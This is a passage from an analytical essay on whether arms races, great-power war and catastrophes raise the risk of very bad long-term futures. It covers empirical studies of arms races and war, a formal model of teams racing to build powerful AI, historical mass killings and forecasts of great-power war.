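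In *Arms Races and Escalation: A Closer Look*, Paul Diehl (1983) could not reproduce Wallace's measure of an arms race, which might also have included cases where only one side was arming. Much of Wallace's evidence came from the two world wars, which he had split into many pairs of countries, counting each pair as a separate case. One pair was the Soviet Union and Japan in 1945, when the war was already under way. After Diehl recoded the cases, the link between arms races and escalation to war nearly disappeared.

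Sample (1997), in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*, repeated the comparison with different combinations of arms-race measures and lists of disputes. She found a positive and statistically significant link in every combination, and removing the controversial world-war pairs made little difference. The table shows Wallace's original result, one of Diehl's, and one from Sample, who applied Diehl's measure to a larger set of disputes between major states.

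| Study | Wars among disputes that followed a race | Wars among other disputes |
|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
| Diehl | 3 of 13 (23%) | 9 of 73 (12%) |
| Sample | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) |

Diehl and Sample disagree less than their conclusions suggest. They found almost the same rate of war after a race, but Diehl had only 13 races, too few to distinguish a doubled risk from luck. In Sample's data, 14 of the 53 disputes that followed a race became wars. If races made no difference, about 6 would have, and a gap that large would arise by chance only about three times in 10,000.

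In that data, a dispute was about three times as likely to become a war if it followed an arms race. But 39 of the 53 disputes that followed a race did not become wars, and 17 of the 31 wars had no arms race before them. Even if races caused the whole difference, removing them would have prevented only about 10 of the 31 wars. Some of the peace was also temporary. Many of the disputes that both Wallace and Diehl had counted as following a race without becoming a war were between countries that were at war with each other within five years.

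All three counts start with disputes, so they leave out any that deterrence prevented. Suppose 100 pairs of rivals race and 100 don't. The racing pairs are so wary of each other that they have only 10 disputes, of which 3 become wars. The others have 40 disputes, of which 4 become wars. Disputes between racing pairs are three times as likely to escalate, but racing has still prevented a war.

*Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles* (Gibler, Rider and Hutchison, 2005) dealt with this problem by identifying arms races independently of disputes, among pairs of strategic rivals from 1816 to 1993. Rivals in arms races had more disputes and more wars than other rivals. This is the best evidence against the idea that conventional arms races keep the peace through deterrence.

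It is harder to show that the races caused the wars. Crescenzi and Diehl (1998), in *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, replied to Sample that researchers still had to find out whether the link was direct, indirect or spurious. A bitter quarrel over territory might make two countries more likely both to arm and to fight, and stopping the build-up would then leave the quarrel in place. A state that has already decided on war will also arm first. Gibler and colleagues tried to allow for existing hostility by modelling the start of a dispute separately from its escalation, and the link remained. But no statistical model can fully measure the hostility between two governments, so some of the effect may still come from the quarrel.

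The evidence makes it reasonable to expect that preventing an arms race would prevent some wars. It isn't direct evidence about the worst futures, because nearly all the wars in these samples did damage that later generations could repair.

### Racing to build the first powerful AI

A race can also end in disaster because the competitors rush. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model a race between n teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

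A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 1 − e if a rival succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e is the enmity between the teams. A team doesn't care who wins when e is 0, and regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster when e is 1. Another parameter, µ, sets how much skill matters compared with recklessness. If µ is 1, abandoning all precautions helps a team as much as going from the lowest capability to the highest. If µ is large, cutting corners helps very little.

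Suppose two teams have µ = 1 and e = 1, and neither knows its own capability or its rival's. Both start with a safety level of 0.8, so each has an even chance of winning. If one team cuts its level to 0.79, its chance of winning rises by about one percentage point. Winning is worth 0.8 to it and losing is worth nothing, so it gains 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.008. But its AI is now more dangerous in the half of cases that it would have won anyway, so it loses 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005. The cut leaves the team better off overall, and the other team has the same reason to make one. They stop at 0.5, where the gain and loss from a further cut are equal.

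The race now ends in disaster half the time. Each team has a 50% chance of winning, and the winner's AI has a 50% chance of working, so each team's expected payoff is 0.25. If both had kept to total safety, each would have had an expected payoff of 0.5. They have a commitment problem, because each would gain by breaking an agreement to be safe.

If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each of n teams chooses a safety level of µ/(en), capped at 1. If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses x/(en − e + 1), also capped at 1, so weaker teams take bigger risks. In the two-team example, a team with a capability of 0.8 would choose a safety level of 0.4, while one with 0.3 would choose 0.15.

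When every team knows the others' capabilities, the leader's safety level is Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is its lead over the second team. Suppose the capabilities are 0.8 and 0.7 and e is 1. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.3, its rival could overtake it by choosing one just below 0.2, and would prefer that gamble to losing. The leader is secure only if it lowers its safety level to 0.1, which means a 90 per cent chance of disaster.

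The table gives the overall chance of disaster that follows from these formulas when µ is 1.

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More enmity always increases the danger in this model, and more teams usually do. Information can also increase it, because a team that discovers it is weak, or that its rival is close behind, has a reason to gamble, while teams that know nothing are never more reckless than average teams would be. Extra teams can reduce the danger slightly when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. If µ is 4 and e is 0.5, going from two teams to five reduces the risk from 4.7 to 4.0 per cent, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team taking chances.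 If every team knows everything, the same change raises the risk from 12 to 27 per cent.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing technology or merging projects. They are more cautious about secrecy, since it can make trust and agreement harder. The teams in the model cannot make binding agreements, so they can use information only to compete. If they could promise to take full precautions, each would need to inspect the other's work to check that it was keeping the promise, and information might then reduce the danger.

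Some of the model's other assumptions could change the answer in either direction. The model has a single finishing line, but developers usually release a series of systems and may become more careful after a small accident. Customers or regulators might also insist on precautions, which would give a safer team an advantage. But the model also assumes that teams know exactly how dangerous their choices are, and teams that underestimated the risk would cut their precautions further. The percentages in the table illustrate how these pressures work, and nobody has measured µ or e for a real race.

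The disaster in the model could be anything that everyone values at zero. If the disaster is extinction, neglecting safety is a reason to fear that humanity won't survive, but not a reason to expect a terrible future if it does. To cause a terrible future, the AI would have to leave survivors in a lasting bad state or fill the world with suffering minds that it creates.

### Rivalry and broken promises about safety

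Rivalry can lead governments to keep developing dangerous technology even after they have agreed to give it up. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans biological weapons, in 1972. But according to 80,000 Hours' *Great power conflict*, the search for military advantage led Soviet decision-makers to keep investing in these weapons for decades. Research facilities accidentally released biological agents, killing dozens of people and risking a pandemic.

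The Soviet Union kept racing to develop biological weapons after the United States, its main rival, publicly renounced them in 1969. A government that distrusts its rival may not believe such a statement, and a weapons laboratory is easy to hide. The case doesn't fit the model of Armstrong and colleagues exactly, since neither side was trying to reach a single goal first. The accidents also did no lasting harm to the world. The best-known one, at Sverdlovsk in 1979, released anthrax, which rarely spreads from person to person. An equally careless accident with a contagious agent could have been far worse.

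A recent change at Anthropic, which develops Claude, is closer to the model. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It rewrote its safety policy in February 2026, and Semafor (2026), in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, reported that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In the model, when competitors know one another's capabilities, the leader similarly takes fewer precautions as its lead shrinks.

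The new policy changed what Anthropic promised, which is not evidence that any of its systems became more dangerous. A company might reasonably think that pausing alone would only let a less careful rival overtake it. But a promise that depends on a lead offers the least protection in a close race, when companies are most tempted to cut corners. Unless competitors agree to slow down together, each one's caution depends on how far behind the others are.

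### What kind of winner does a race produce?

Tobias Baumann, who wrote the Center on Long-Term Risk's list of s-risk factors, thinks that people could prevent most s-risks if they had the will, but that some require precautions long before any suffering begins, such as giving a powerful AI surrogate goals. Competitors in an arms race have an incentive to skip such work so they can develop their technology faster. At worst, the race could turn into an escalating conflict. He contrasts this with a world where rivals coordinate well enough to deal with risks without fear of losing out.

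This kind of neglect could be harder to notice than the kind in the model. An AI might do everything its developer had tested for and make the developer rich, yet carry out horrifying threats when it later met a hostile AI. The developer would have won the race with or without the missing precaution, so competition would do little to correct the mistake. Baumann doesn't estimate how often this would happen. His argument is also weaker for precautions that take almost no time or effort, because even a developer in a hurry could include them.

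Competition could also change which values survive. Suppose that groups that reinvest everything they have grow by 5 per cent a year, while groups that spend a little on the welfare of others grow by 4 per cent. If the faster-growing groups start with 1 per cent of the world's resources, they will have more than half after 500 years and over 99 per cent after 1,000. This could happen without anyone winning a war or even wanting the result. But the gap in growth rates would have to last for centuries, and a modest tax or a shared rule could close it. Groups that treat others well may also grow faster because more people are willing to trade with them. This kind of competition is therefore most worrying where no common authority can make rules and cooperation brings little advantage.

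A race with a single winner could have the same effect much faster. Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, but their formulas can be adapted to two teams that differ. Let µ be 1 again, with neither team knowing any capabilities. One team is relaxed about losing (e = 0), and the other hates losing (e = 1). The relaxed team takes full precautions. The hostile team does best by lowering its safety level to about 0.82, which lets it win two races out of three. Overall, the hostile team builds a working AI 54 per cent of the time and the relaxed team 33 per cent, while the remaining 12 per cent of races end in disaster. The teams are equally skilled, so the hostile team's advantage comes entirely from how much it minds losing.

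A team can be hostile to its rival without being cruel, and it might hate to lose because it has good reason to fear what the rival would do. The example shows only that a race can favour people who are willing to endanger everyone to win. If such people are also worse rulers on average, the race will make the future worse even when it causes no disaster.

The harm would last only if the winner could turn its lead into lock-in. It would need a large enough advantage to control its rivals, keep them from catching up, and preserve its aims through changes of leadership. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested one in 1949, but it did not impose its will on the world. A lead in AI might last longer if the winner could use the technology to improve it further, or to detect and stop every competing project. The winner might also use AI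 to preserve its aims.

Baumann suggests in a footnote that a singleton, a single agent or organisation that controls the whole world, might not need to police hostile actors, because no other actors would be left. But the competing agents that came before it would have shaped it. A world government that grew out of a bitter race might therefore end the rivalry but keep the habits and hatreds it produced. Brian Tomasik has tried to estimate how much worse a future that began with such a race would be, though any figure must rest heavily on judgement. Baumann thinks a world of many actors might persist for a very long time, in which case no winner would lock anything in.

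### The case for racing anyway

Some arms races may prevent war. Suppose that each missile a country fires has a 90 per cent chance of destroying one of its enemy's missiles on the ground. If both sides have 10, a surprise attack leaves the victim with one on average, and the attacker might accept the risk of retaliation. If both have 1,000, about 100 survive, enough to make the attack suicidal. Reducing both arsenals from 1,000 to 10 would therefore increase the danger of an attack. Michael Intriligator and Dagobert Brito used a formal model to argue that certain arms races can lead to peace and certain disarming races to war. *Arms Races and War Initiation* argues that their model relies on questionable assumptions about when states would launch a nuclear attack, what would deter them, and what nuclear war would be like.

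The number of nuclear warheads in the world rose from about 300 in 1950 to over 64,000 in 1986, and the superpowers never fought each other directly. The 80,000 Hours profile also describes frequent accidents and false alarms, some of which left the decision about nuclear war to a few people under great stress. It suggests that technology may have made war less likely but deadlier, with an unclear effect on overall risk. If, for example, a build-up cut the yearly chance of war from 2 per cent to 0.5 per cent but made the war ten times as deadly, expected deaths would be two and a half times as high. A rare war from which nobody could recover might also matter more for the long-term future than several recoverable ones.

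Races can also stop short of either war or victory. In a later model by Fearon, both sides know each other's situation and can build up to a stable level of arms. When states are uncertain about each other, they may use a build-up to reveal information, according to *Uncertainty, salient stakes, and the causes of conventional arms races*. A government that learns how much its rival is willing to spend has less reason to overestimate its own chances, so the two may find it easier to reach a deal. The nuclear arms race did lead to agreements, and stockpiles fell a long way after 1986. But a build-up can help in this way only if both sides survive it and neither gains a decisive lead first, which is less likely with a technology that could change the balance of power within months.

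A harder argument for racing to answer is that the careful side ought to win. In the example of the relaxed and hostile teams, suppose the relaxed team dropped out. With no one left to beat, the hostile team would take full precautions, and the chance of disaster would fall from 12 per cent to zero. But the hostile team would be certain to win. Whether someone would want the relaxed team to compete therefore depends on whether they fear the hostile team's rule more than an accident.

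If a future under the relaxed team is worth 100 and a disaster is worth 0, competing is better when a future under the hostile team would be worth less than about 73. A team that expected its rival to set up a permanent tyranny would therefore have a strong reason to stay in the race, even at some risk to everyone.

But both teams can reason this way. If each believes that it is the careful one and that its rival's victory would be a catastrophe, they will behave like the two hostile teams in the earlier example rather than the relaxed team in this one. Those hostile teams each cut their precautions by half and cause a disaster in every second race.

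## Does history support the link between war and the worst outcomes?

History can show whether the worst things people have done coincided with war, and whether the wars that might matter most are likely to happen again. But nothing in the past meets the definition of an s-risk, so there is no example of how one would begin.

### Mass killing during and after wars

The Second World War killed about 66 million people, or 3 per cent of the world's population, according to 80,000 Hours. About 17 million of them died in battle, and most of the rest died from bombing, hunger, disease, mistreatment in captivity or mass murder. The Nazi government had persecuted Jews since 1933, but it began killing them systematically in 1941, during its invasion of the Soviet Union. Most of the six million Jews it murdered had lived outside Germany before the war, so it could reach them only by conquest.

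Civilians have fared worse than soldiers in other conflicts too. In *Introducing the Targeted Mass Killing Dataset*, Butcher, Goldsmith and colleagues (2020) cite an estimate that genocide and mass killing have killed more than 84 million civilians since 1900, while roughly 36 million combatants died in wars. If war leads to terrible outcomes, it may do so mainly through violence against unarmed people.

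The best-known evidence on timing is Harff's *No Lessons Learned from the Holocaust?* (2003), which lists 37 genocides and politicides (campaigns to destroy a group because of its political opposition) that began between 1955 and 1998. All but one began during or just after a political upheaval. The exception was Syria's campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood in 1981–82. The Brotherhood was in revolt, but on too small a scale to count as a revolutionary war in Harff's data.

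Harff's "political upheaval" includes war, but also coups, revolutions, other violent or abrupt changes of regime, and defeat by another state. War was the most common kind. Of the 37 episodes, 24 coincided with ethnic wars and 14 with revolutionary wars, while 14 followed a damaging change of regime. Some episodes belong to more than one of these groups.

Harff describes two usual paths to mass killing. In one, a side in a civil war tries to destroy the population that supports its opponents, as in Guatemala and Sudan. In the other, a new elite takes power, usually through civil war or revolution, and sets out to purify society. The Khmer Rouge did this in Cambodia, where she puts the number of victims between 1.9 and 3.5 million. The second path is closer to the futures that Brauner and Grosse-Holz feared, because the killing starts after the new elite has won and its targets need not threaten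 anyone.

Harff examined 126 upheavals (internal wars and regime collapses) from 1955 to 1997, and 35 of them, or 28 per cent, led to a genocide or politicide. But 97 per cent of such mass killings came with upheaval, and the claim about the worst outcomes depends on that share.

Harff also built a statistical model to identify which upheavals would lead to mass killing, using factors such as the rulers' ideology, how autocratic they were and whether the country had a history of genocide. It classified 74 per cent of past cases correctly. Hazlett (2011) tested the model on more than ten years of new data in *New Lessons Learned?* and found that it gave no usable forecast without adjustment. That result casts doubt on Harff's account of which upheavals are the most dangerous, but much less on her finding that mass killing rarely starts without an upheaval.

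Later research supports the link with war itself. *Development and the Risk of Mass Atrocities* (Hoeffler, 2016) reports that about 93 per cent of mass atrocities between 1900 and 2013 took place during civil wars. It also reviews statistical studies covering many countries, in which civil war was among the most reliable predictors of these atrocities. One of those studies, by Easterly, Gatti and Kurlat, covered 1820 to 1998 and found that wars made mass killings more likely and larger.

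Hoeffler calls these factors correlates rather than causes. A government that already hates a minority may provoke a rebellion and then massacre the minority, in which case the hatred explains both the rebellion and the massacre. But she also gives reasons to think war makes some killing worthwhile for those who order it. Armies and rebels kill civilians to deprive their enemies of support, frighten others into cooperating, or let their fighters take land and goods, and a government at peace has less use for such methods.

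Disorder also makes it easier for a few willing people to do great harm. According to research that Hoeffler cites, leaders in Bosnia and Rwanda had trouble getting regular soldiers to kill civilians, so they recruited thugs, some from prisons. A study of Rwanda estimated that about a tenth of the killers caused 83 per cent of the deaths.

Nearly all of this evidence concerns wars within countries, while Brauner and Grosse-Holz were thinking largely of hostility and arms races between states, so applying the evidence to their concern needs a further argument. A war between states can cause the kind of upheaval that Harff studied, as when the First World War helped bring down the Russian monarchy and led to a civil war. But many of the conflicts on her list had local causes, and better relations between the great powers might have done little to prevent them.

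### Atrocities without a war

China was not fighting a major war when it suffered what was probably the deadliest famine in history, between 1959 and 1961. Most estimates of the death toll fall between 15 and 45 million. During the Great Leap Forward, Mao Zedong's campaign to industrialise the country rapidly, the government forced peasants onto communes and took grain from them based on wildly exaggerated harvest reports. It kept exporting food while people starved, and officials who told the truth risked punishment.

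Harff's list includes China's 1959 campaign in Tibet and the Cultural Revolution but not the famine, because she counts only policies intended to destroy a particular group. She estimates that all the genocides and politicides since the Second World War killed 12 to 22 million people. If the famine killed 30 million, adding it to her upper figure would bring the total to 52 million, and the famine would account for 58 per cent of it. Much of the link between war and mass death therefore depends on leaving out people whom governments killed through recklessness or indifference.

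The Gulag, the Soviet system of forced-labour camps, also operated mainly in peacetime. About 18 million people passed through it between 1930 and 1953. Soviet archives record around 1.6 million deaths in its camps and colonies, although this leaves out many prisoners released when they were close to death. But the Gulag is a mixed case, because the Bolsheviks built their first camps during a civil war, and roughly half of the recorded deaths came during the war with Germany, when food was short and prisoners were fed last.

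Atlantic slavery was one of the worst things that has ever happened in scale, intensity and duration, and it lasted much longer than any war. Traders forced about 12.5 million Africans onto ships between the sixteenth and nineteenth centuries, and about 10.7 million survived the crossing. Owners held the survivors and their descendants as property for life. African wars and raids supplied many of the captives, but European demand for sugar, cotton and tobacco kept the system going, and it ran normally when the European powers were at peace.

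For people who count animals, factory farming is an even larger case. Farmers kill about 75 billion chickens a year. If these birds live for six weeks on average, that comes to 8.6 billion years of chicken life annually. If half of that time is spent in misery, and a miserable year for a chicken matters one-hundredth as much as one for a human, the total is equivalent to 43 million human years of misery a year. The figure rises with the moral weight given to chickens, and is zero for someone who gives them none. Companies built this system because it was a cheap way to raise animals, and most customers did not ask about it. War did not produce it, and nobody runs it out of hatred.

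The dispute over how many people governments have killed is largely about how to classify such cases. The political scientist Rudolph Rummel coined the word "democide" for killing by governments outside battle. He first estimated the total for 1900 to 1987 at about 170 million. He later raised his estimate for the whole century to about 262 million, after deciding that Mao was responsible for the famine and that colonial rulers had killed far more people than he had assumed.

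| Estimate | Period | What it counts | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harff | Since the Second World War | Genocide and politicide | 12–22 million |
| Cited by Butcher and colleagues | Since 1900 | Genocide and mass killing of civilians | Over 84 million |
| Rummel's first total | 1900–1987 | Killing by governments outside battle | About 170 million |
| Rummel's later total | 1900–1999 | The same, with the Chinese famine and more colonial deaths | About 262 million |

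Rummel's totals have problems besides their breadth. He combined published estimates of very uneven quality, many of them from before the Soviet archives opened. He attributed around 62 million deaths to the Soviet government, about 39 million of them from forced labour. The archives are incomplete, but for his forced-labour figure to be right, they would have to be missing more than nine in ten of the deaths in the camps, which seems implausible. Butcher and colleagues add that his data leave out killing by rebels and other non-state groups, and that nobody has updated them past 1999.

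Even so, the narrower counts leave out some of the suffering that governments cause. Harff would exclude a peasant starved by a grain quota, for example, or a labourer worked to death on a rubber plantation. The more of these deaths a count includes, the weaker its link with war becomes. Rummel himself found that war and domestic rebellion both helped to explain democide, but he stressed unchecked power most.

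### Could the worst futures be peaceful?

These cases suggest an objection to the claim that the worst futures probably involve war. A war needs at least two sides that can fight. Where one side is completely dominant, there may be no fighting, and its victims may be worse off because they can't fight back. Chicken farming, for example, involves no war, and a dataset of armed conflicts would not record the enslavement of a population that can't rebel.

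Indifference could also do more harm than hostility, because it is easier to sustain. A government that wants to kill its enemies has to spend money, take risks and rely on officials who may refuse, while a profitable system that happens to hurt those it uses covers its own costs.

The main reply is that war often brings cruel regimes to power, even if they later govern in peace. The Bolsheviks seized power during the First World War and kept it by winning the Russian Civil War. The Chinese Communists took power by winning a civil war ten years before the famine. The Soviet Union set up North Korea's government after occupying the area at the end of the Second World War, and that government survived the Korean War only because China intervened.

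The reply is a good one for those regimes, but the same reasoning could link war to almost any regime, because almost every state has a war somewhere in its past. If a war within the previous century were enough to make a link, Denmark's welfare state would also count as an outcome that involved war. Better evidence would be that cruel regimes come out of wars more often than decent ones do, or more often than they come out of peaceful politics.

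The historical record is mixed. Harff's figures suggest that upheaval greatly raises the risk of mass killing, at least in the short run. But Adolf Hitler was legally appointed chancellor in a country at peace, although defeat in the First World War had helped his movement grow. War has also ended some of the worst systems. The Union's victory in the American Civil War freed nearly four million enslaved people, and the Allied victory in 1945 destroyed Nazi rule. 80,000 Hours points out that most of the world was autocratic before the Second World War, and that a wave of democratisation followed it.

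The reply hardly works for slavery and factory farming. Both grew out of commerce over a long period, and no single war put anyone in a position to start them. Someone who thinks the greatest danger is a future in which powerless minds are used as raw material should therefore expect less benefit from preventing war than someone who fears a vengeful conqueror.

The historical evidence solidly supports the claim that deliberate campaigns to exterminate people seldom begin without a war or a collapse of the political order. This claim is narrower than the one Brauner and Grosse-Holz made. Harm from indifference, which may have been greater in total, often occurs without war or political collapse.

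### How likely is a great-power war?

Whether wars between great powers are a major source of terrible futures matters little if such wars are over for good. Over the past 500 years there have been about two per century, which, taken at face value, is a 2 per cent risk each year. At that rate, the chance of at least one in 80 years is about 80 per cent (1 − 0.98^80).

The result depends partly on which wars count. The figure of two per century comes from the political scientist Jack Levy, among others. He counted ten "general wars", each involving at least two-thirds of the great powers and killing more than 1,000 people in battle per million of population. Seven studies he compared averaged 1.5 per century, which lowers the chance over 80 years to 70 per cent. Smaller wars between two great powers have been more frequent.

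A more serious weakness is that the calculation assumes the risk is the same every year, whatever happened in earlier years. But one war can make another more or less likely. The Second World War grew partly out of the settlement of the first, and exhausted countries may avoid fighting for a generation. The risk may also have changed since 1945. Nuclear weapons have made war between their owners close to suicidal. Democracies, which almost never fight each other, have grown from under 10 per cent of countries to about half, and trade has increased enormously.

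The psychologist Steven Pinker is the best-known defender of the view that the decline in war is real. In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), he argued that violence of many kinds has declined over the centuries, and that the absence of war between the great powers since 1945 reflects lasting changes in how states and people behave. On his account, the era of Louis XIV is a poor guide to the risk of such a war today.

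Aaron Clauset (2018) tested whether the post-war peace is long enough to show such a change. His models, which held the risk and likely size of wars constant from 1823 to 2003, often produced quiet periods like the one since 1945, as well as violent ones like the 30 years before it. By his calculation, the peace would have to last another 100 to 140 years before chance became an implausible explanation. Bear Braumoeller reached a similarly sceptical conclusion in *Only the Dead* (2019).

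Pinker and Clauset disagree less than it seems. Clauset showed that the number of wars alone can't yet prove a decline, but there may still have been one. Wars are so rare that even a large fall in the risk would take a long time to become visible. Pinker's case rests mostly on the causes he identifies, which Clauset didn't claim to have refuted, so it is reasonable to give both views some weight.

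Suppose that someone in 1945 thought the annual risk of great-power war was equally likely to have stayed at 2 per cent or fallen to 0.5 per cent. The chance of eighty years without such a war was 20 per cent on the first view and 67 per cent on the second. After those eighty years, that person should give the first view a probability of about 23 per cent. The chance of at least one great-power war in the next 80 years is then 44 per cent, compared with 80 per cent if the annual risk were known to be 2 per cent. The 80,000 Hours profile's author had earlier calculated a 45 per cent chance between 2023 and 2100, also after adjusting the historical rate downwards.

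The profile's main estimate is a chance of about one in three that great powers will go to war before 2050. This is a judgement based on the historical rate of such wars, reasons why leaders might fight or blunder into fighting, and forecasts from Metaculus, a website that combines many people's predictions. In 2023, forecasters there gave a 17 per cent chance of war between the United States and China before 2035, 19 per cent for China and India before 2035, and 20 per cent for the United States and Russia before 2050. If these three risks were independent, the chance of at least one such war would be 46 per cent. They probably aren't independent, because international tension would raise all three. The combined chance is therefore probably lower, and the forecasts roughly support an estimate of one in three.

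The estimate also includes conflicts much smaller than a third world war. It counts any conflict with at least 1,000 battle deaths in a year and at least one of the United States, China, Russia and India on each side. The fighting between American and Chinese troops in Korea would have qualified, and so would a month of heavy fighting between China and India in the Himalayas. Metaculus forecasters gave a 20 per cent chance of a world war before 2050 that involved a large part of the world and killed more than ten million people.

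### The record up to 2026

Most of those forecasts date from 2023, and conflict has increased since then. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program, which keeps the most widely used record of armed conflict, counted 65 conflicts in 2025 in which at least one side was a state (*UCDP*, 2026). That is the most in any year since its records begin in 1946. Thirteen of them were wars (conflicts with at least 1,000 battle deaths in the year), the most since 1992. Conflicts between states rose from two in 2023 to eight in 2025, also a record.

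Organised violence killed about 244,600 people in 2025, up from 187,000 in 2024. The 2024 figure comes from OPB's *Conflicts are on the rise globally, at the highest level since WWII* (2026). The war between Russia and Ukraine accounted for at least 94,700 of the 2025 deaths. Rustad's *Conflict trends* (2026), a paper for the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), uses the same data but puts the 2025 total at more than 255,000, while a PRIO press release gives 245,000. All three totals show an increase from 2024.

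The recent killings in Sudan fit the older pattern of mass killing in wartime. Worldwide deaths from deliberate attacks on civilians rose from 14,200 in 2024 to 76,500 in 2025, according to Rustad. The 2025 figure was the highest since 1994, the year of the Rwandan genocide. Rustad attributes the increase to Sudan, where paramilitary forces carried out massacres after capturing the city of El Fasher.

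These numbers are alarming, but they don't show that the long peace has ended. Uppsala's threshold for a conflict is only 25 battle deaths in a year, and there are far more states now than in 1946, so more conflicts are possible within and between them. The Second World War killed about 11 million people a year, some 45 times as many as died in all the organised violence of 2025. None of the eight conflicts between states was a full-scale war between great powers. But PRIO lists one between India and Pakistan, which both have nuclear weapons, and others that involved Israel, Iran and the United States.

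Governments are also preparing for more war. World military spending rose by 2.9 per cent after inflation in 2025, to $2,887 billion, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2026). It was the eleventh annual increase in a row, and spending was 41 per cent higher than in 2016. The rise would have been larger if the United States had not sharply reduced its military aid to other countries. Spending outside the United States grew by 9.2 per cent. Part of the growth since 2016 reflects a richer world, however, because military spending rose only slightly as a share of the world economy, from 2.2 to 2.5 per cent.

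The number of nuclear weapons may also start rising soon. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) estimates there were 12,187 warheads in January 2026, of which 4,012 were on missiles or at bomber bases. The total has fallen since the Cold War because Russia and the United States have dismantled old warheads faster than countries have deployed new ones, but SIPRI expects that to reverse. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor. China now has around 620 warheads and is adding to them faster than any other country.

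In May 2025, India attacked Pakistani air and missile bases that probably had nuclear roles, yet both sides took steps to avoid escalation. This could be evidence that nuclear-armed states know how to limit a conflict, but also that they are now willing to attack each other.

### How large could a war become?

Most wars are small, and a few are vastly larger than the rest. The standard dataset, Correlates of War, lists 95 wars between states since 1816. Half of them killed no more than about 8,000 people in battle, but the average is 334,000, because the Second World War accounts for over half of the battle deaths in the dataset. Statisticians call such a distribution heavy-tailed.

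The mathematician Lewis Fry Richardson found that wars become about three times rarer with each tenfold increase in deaths. By this rule, out of 1,000 wars that each killed at least 1,000 people, about 111 would kill at least 100,000, 12 would kill at least 10 million, and 4 would kill at least 100 million. Because deaths per war rise faster than frequency falls, each tenfold step up in size adds over three times as many deaths as the step below. If the pattern continued, most of the expected deaths from future wars would come from wars bigger than any so far.

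We can learn little about the danger of a very large war from several quiet decades. No European war from 1816 to 1913 came close to the scale of the two world wars fought in the next 30 years. Their scale surprised even the leaders who started them.

Nobody knows whether the pattern continues. Clauset and two colleagues showed in 2009 that other curves fit the data on wars about as well as Richardson's rule, and most of those curves make gigantic wars much less likely. There have been too few very large wars to tell which curve is right. Some past conflicts killed a larger share of the people they affected than the Second World War did. Genghis Khan's conquests may have killed nearly a tenth of everyone alive, and the Paraguayan War of 1864–70 may have killed a quarter of Paraguay's population. So nothing suggests that the Second World War was close to an upper limit on how deadly a war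 can be.

80,000 Hours puts the chance that a war will do existential damage in the next century between 0.05 and 2 per cent, and uses this line of thought for the upper end. Braumoeller fitted a curve like Richardson's to the data and extended it to a war that would kill everyone. On that curve, any given war has at least a 1 in 3,300 chance of reaching that size. With about 50 wars in a century, the total risk of extinction would be 1.5 per cent.

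This estimate could be too high, because a war that killed everyone would be more than 100 times as deadly as the Second World War, and leaders would have every reason to stop before then. It could also be too low, because the data go back to wars fought with cannons and cavalry and omit civilian deaths. The profile gives more weight to the first problem and sets its upper figure for extinction at 1 per cent.

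The lower figure comes from adding up the risks from five sources: conventional war, nuclear war, biological weapons, AI and technologies yet to be invented. 80,000 Hours had estimated the direct existential risk from nuclear weapons at 0.01 per cent over a century. The profile's guess is that half of this, 0.005 per cent, comes from a major war, and it assumes the same figure for each of the other four sources. The sum is 0.025 per cent, or 1 in 4,000. The results of the two methods differ by a factor of 40, so the size of the risk is very uncertain.

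The estimate of 0.025–1 per cent covers only extinction. The profile doubles it to 0.05–2 per cent to include wars that leave survivors but permanently damage their future. According to the profile, the two risks might be roughly equal because wars somewhat smaller than an extinction-level war are more likely but have more ambiguous long-term effects, though this is "really hard to say".

Only the added half applies to non-extinction outcomes, and it rests on that guess rather than on data about wars. It also covers every kind of serious and lasting damage, so the chance of one of the very worst outcomes would be lower. But the estimate leaves out indirect harm, such as a war that wrecks cooperation between states and so makes a later AI disaster more likely. If war endangers the long-term future mainly through such harm, even the upper figure could be too low.

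## What would a catastrophe do to the values and politics of its survivors?

A nuclear war that killed two billion people would leave about six billion alive. Preventing it would change the long-term future but would not prevent extinction, because humanity would have survived the war. How much that change matters depends on what kind of society the survivors would have built.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue for reducing extinction risk partly because efforts against pandemics, nuclear war and runaway climate change would mostly prevent disasters with survivors. All three are far more likely to cause a global catastrophe than to kill everyone. Such a catastrophe could set off the AI race they feared, through scarcity or war. It could also end a period of social progress that is unusually promising by historical standards. Nobody understands well what drives this progress, so nobody can be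 confident that it would start again.

They estimate that preventing such catastrophes has about 50 per cent of the long-term benefit of preventing extinction. This is a Fermi estimate, which multiplies a few rough guesses together.

### What would make the figure 50 per cent?

Their article gives only the result, but the simplest estimate of this kind multiplies r, the number of catastrophes with survivors that we should expect for each extinction, by d, the share of the future's value that such a catastrophe would destroy on average. If an effort lowers both risks by the same proportion, preventing catastrophes is worth r × d times as much as preventing extinction. If r is 10 and d is 5 per cent, it is worth half as much.

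The Global Catastrophic Risks Survey, an informal poll at a 2008 conference in Oxford, gives some historical figures for r. Participants estimated the chance of various disasters before 2100, and Brian Tomasik reproduces their median answers in *How Would Catastrophic Risks Affect Prospects for Compromise?* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2013). The last two columns of the table follow from those answers.

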